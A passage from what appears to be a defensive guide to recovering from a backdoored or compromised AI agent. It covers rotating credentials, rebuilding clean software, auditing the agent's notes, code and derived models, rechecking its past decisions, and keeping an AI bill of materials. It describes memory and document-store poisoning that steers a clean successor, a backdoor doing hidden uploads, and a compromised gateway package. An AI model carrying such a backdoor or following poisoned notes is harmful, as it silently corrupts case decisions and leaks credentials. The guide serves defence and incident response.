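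2. From a clean machine, it replaces every key and password that the old software could read, and cancels the old ones. If it did this before disconnecting the agent, hostile software might read the new keys too. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as compromised.
3. It works out the earliest date on which the tampering could have begun. Everything the agent produced after that date is suspect.
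4. It rebuilds the connecting software from a version known to be clean, and starts the new model with an empty memory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a correct checksum for the model says nothing about a poisoned document store, start-up file or tool setting.
5. It reviews the old notes and documents, and restores only those that staff can confirm from another source.
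6. It reviews the programs that the old model wrote, starting with any that handle passwords or connect to the internet.
7. It withdraws every model that it trained on the old model's answers.
8. It rechecks past decisions and corrects the case files.

The notes in the fifth step are easy to overlook. Pallakonda and colleagues cite earlier research on attacks that poison an agent's memory or the documents it retrieves and leave the model unchanged. If the old agent wrote "complaints about this company are usually duplicates", a clean successor may read the note and give those complaints low urgency. The successor would be following its instructions, so neither testing the model nor scanning its weights would find the cause. The office should also reconstruct what the old agent did from the log of its tool calls, not from its own summaries. A clean model may be able to help, since the original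 model in *SilentCall* usually mentioned the hidden upload when the upload appeared in the conversation.

Finding the code the old model wrote may be difficult, especially in a system as large as Maven. Some programming tools label their work, and Kim found a label naming an AI assistant as co-author on 43% of the changes that matched a model's retirement. Where there is no label, the office has to search by date and ask its staff.

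Reese and colleagues report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain that the model is clean. Withdrawing the trained models and retraining from an unaffected base, without the suspect answers, is therefore safer than trying to repair them.

The last step can take the most staff time. If the agent handled 18,000 letters and staff need five minutes to check each one, a full review takes 1,500 hours. The new model could process the letters again for $180, at one cent each. If its results differed from the old model's on 4% of them, staff would have 720 letters to read, which would take 60 hours. They should also read every letter that contains a known or suspected trigger, even if the two models' results match.

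### What an AI bill of materials should record

This clean-up is much faster if the office already has an AI bill of materials, which is an inventory of the models, data and software in a system, preferably searchable by a program. The office also needs to know what the model could access and what it produced, which a bill of materials doesn't normally list.

| Entry | What to record | What it helps the office find |
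|---|---|---|
| Models | Supplier, exact version, base model, checksum | Other systems that use the tampered model or a close relative |
| Software | Every package, including those that other packages install, with version and date | Machines that installed a malicious gateway |
| Data | Source and date of each training set and document store | Models that learned from suspect data |
| Access | Which component can read which key, but not the key itself | Keys to replace |
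| Output | Code, notes and training examples from each model | Everything the old model left behind |

The software entry would have been particularly useful in March, when some organisations had LiteLLM without choosing to install it. The model entry helps people find model names that developers wrote directly into programs, which are easy to miss.

Some of the information in a bill of materials comes from suppliers and may be wrong. The office can check some entries by running the identity tests or by comparing the mistakes that two supposedly unrelated models make. It should also have its installation software update the list automatically, because a list that staff maintain by hand will probably be out of date when they need it.
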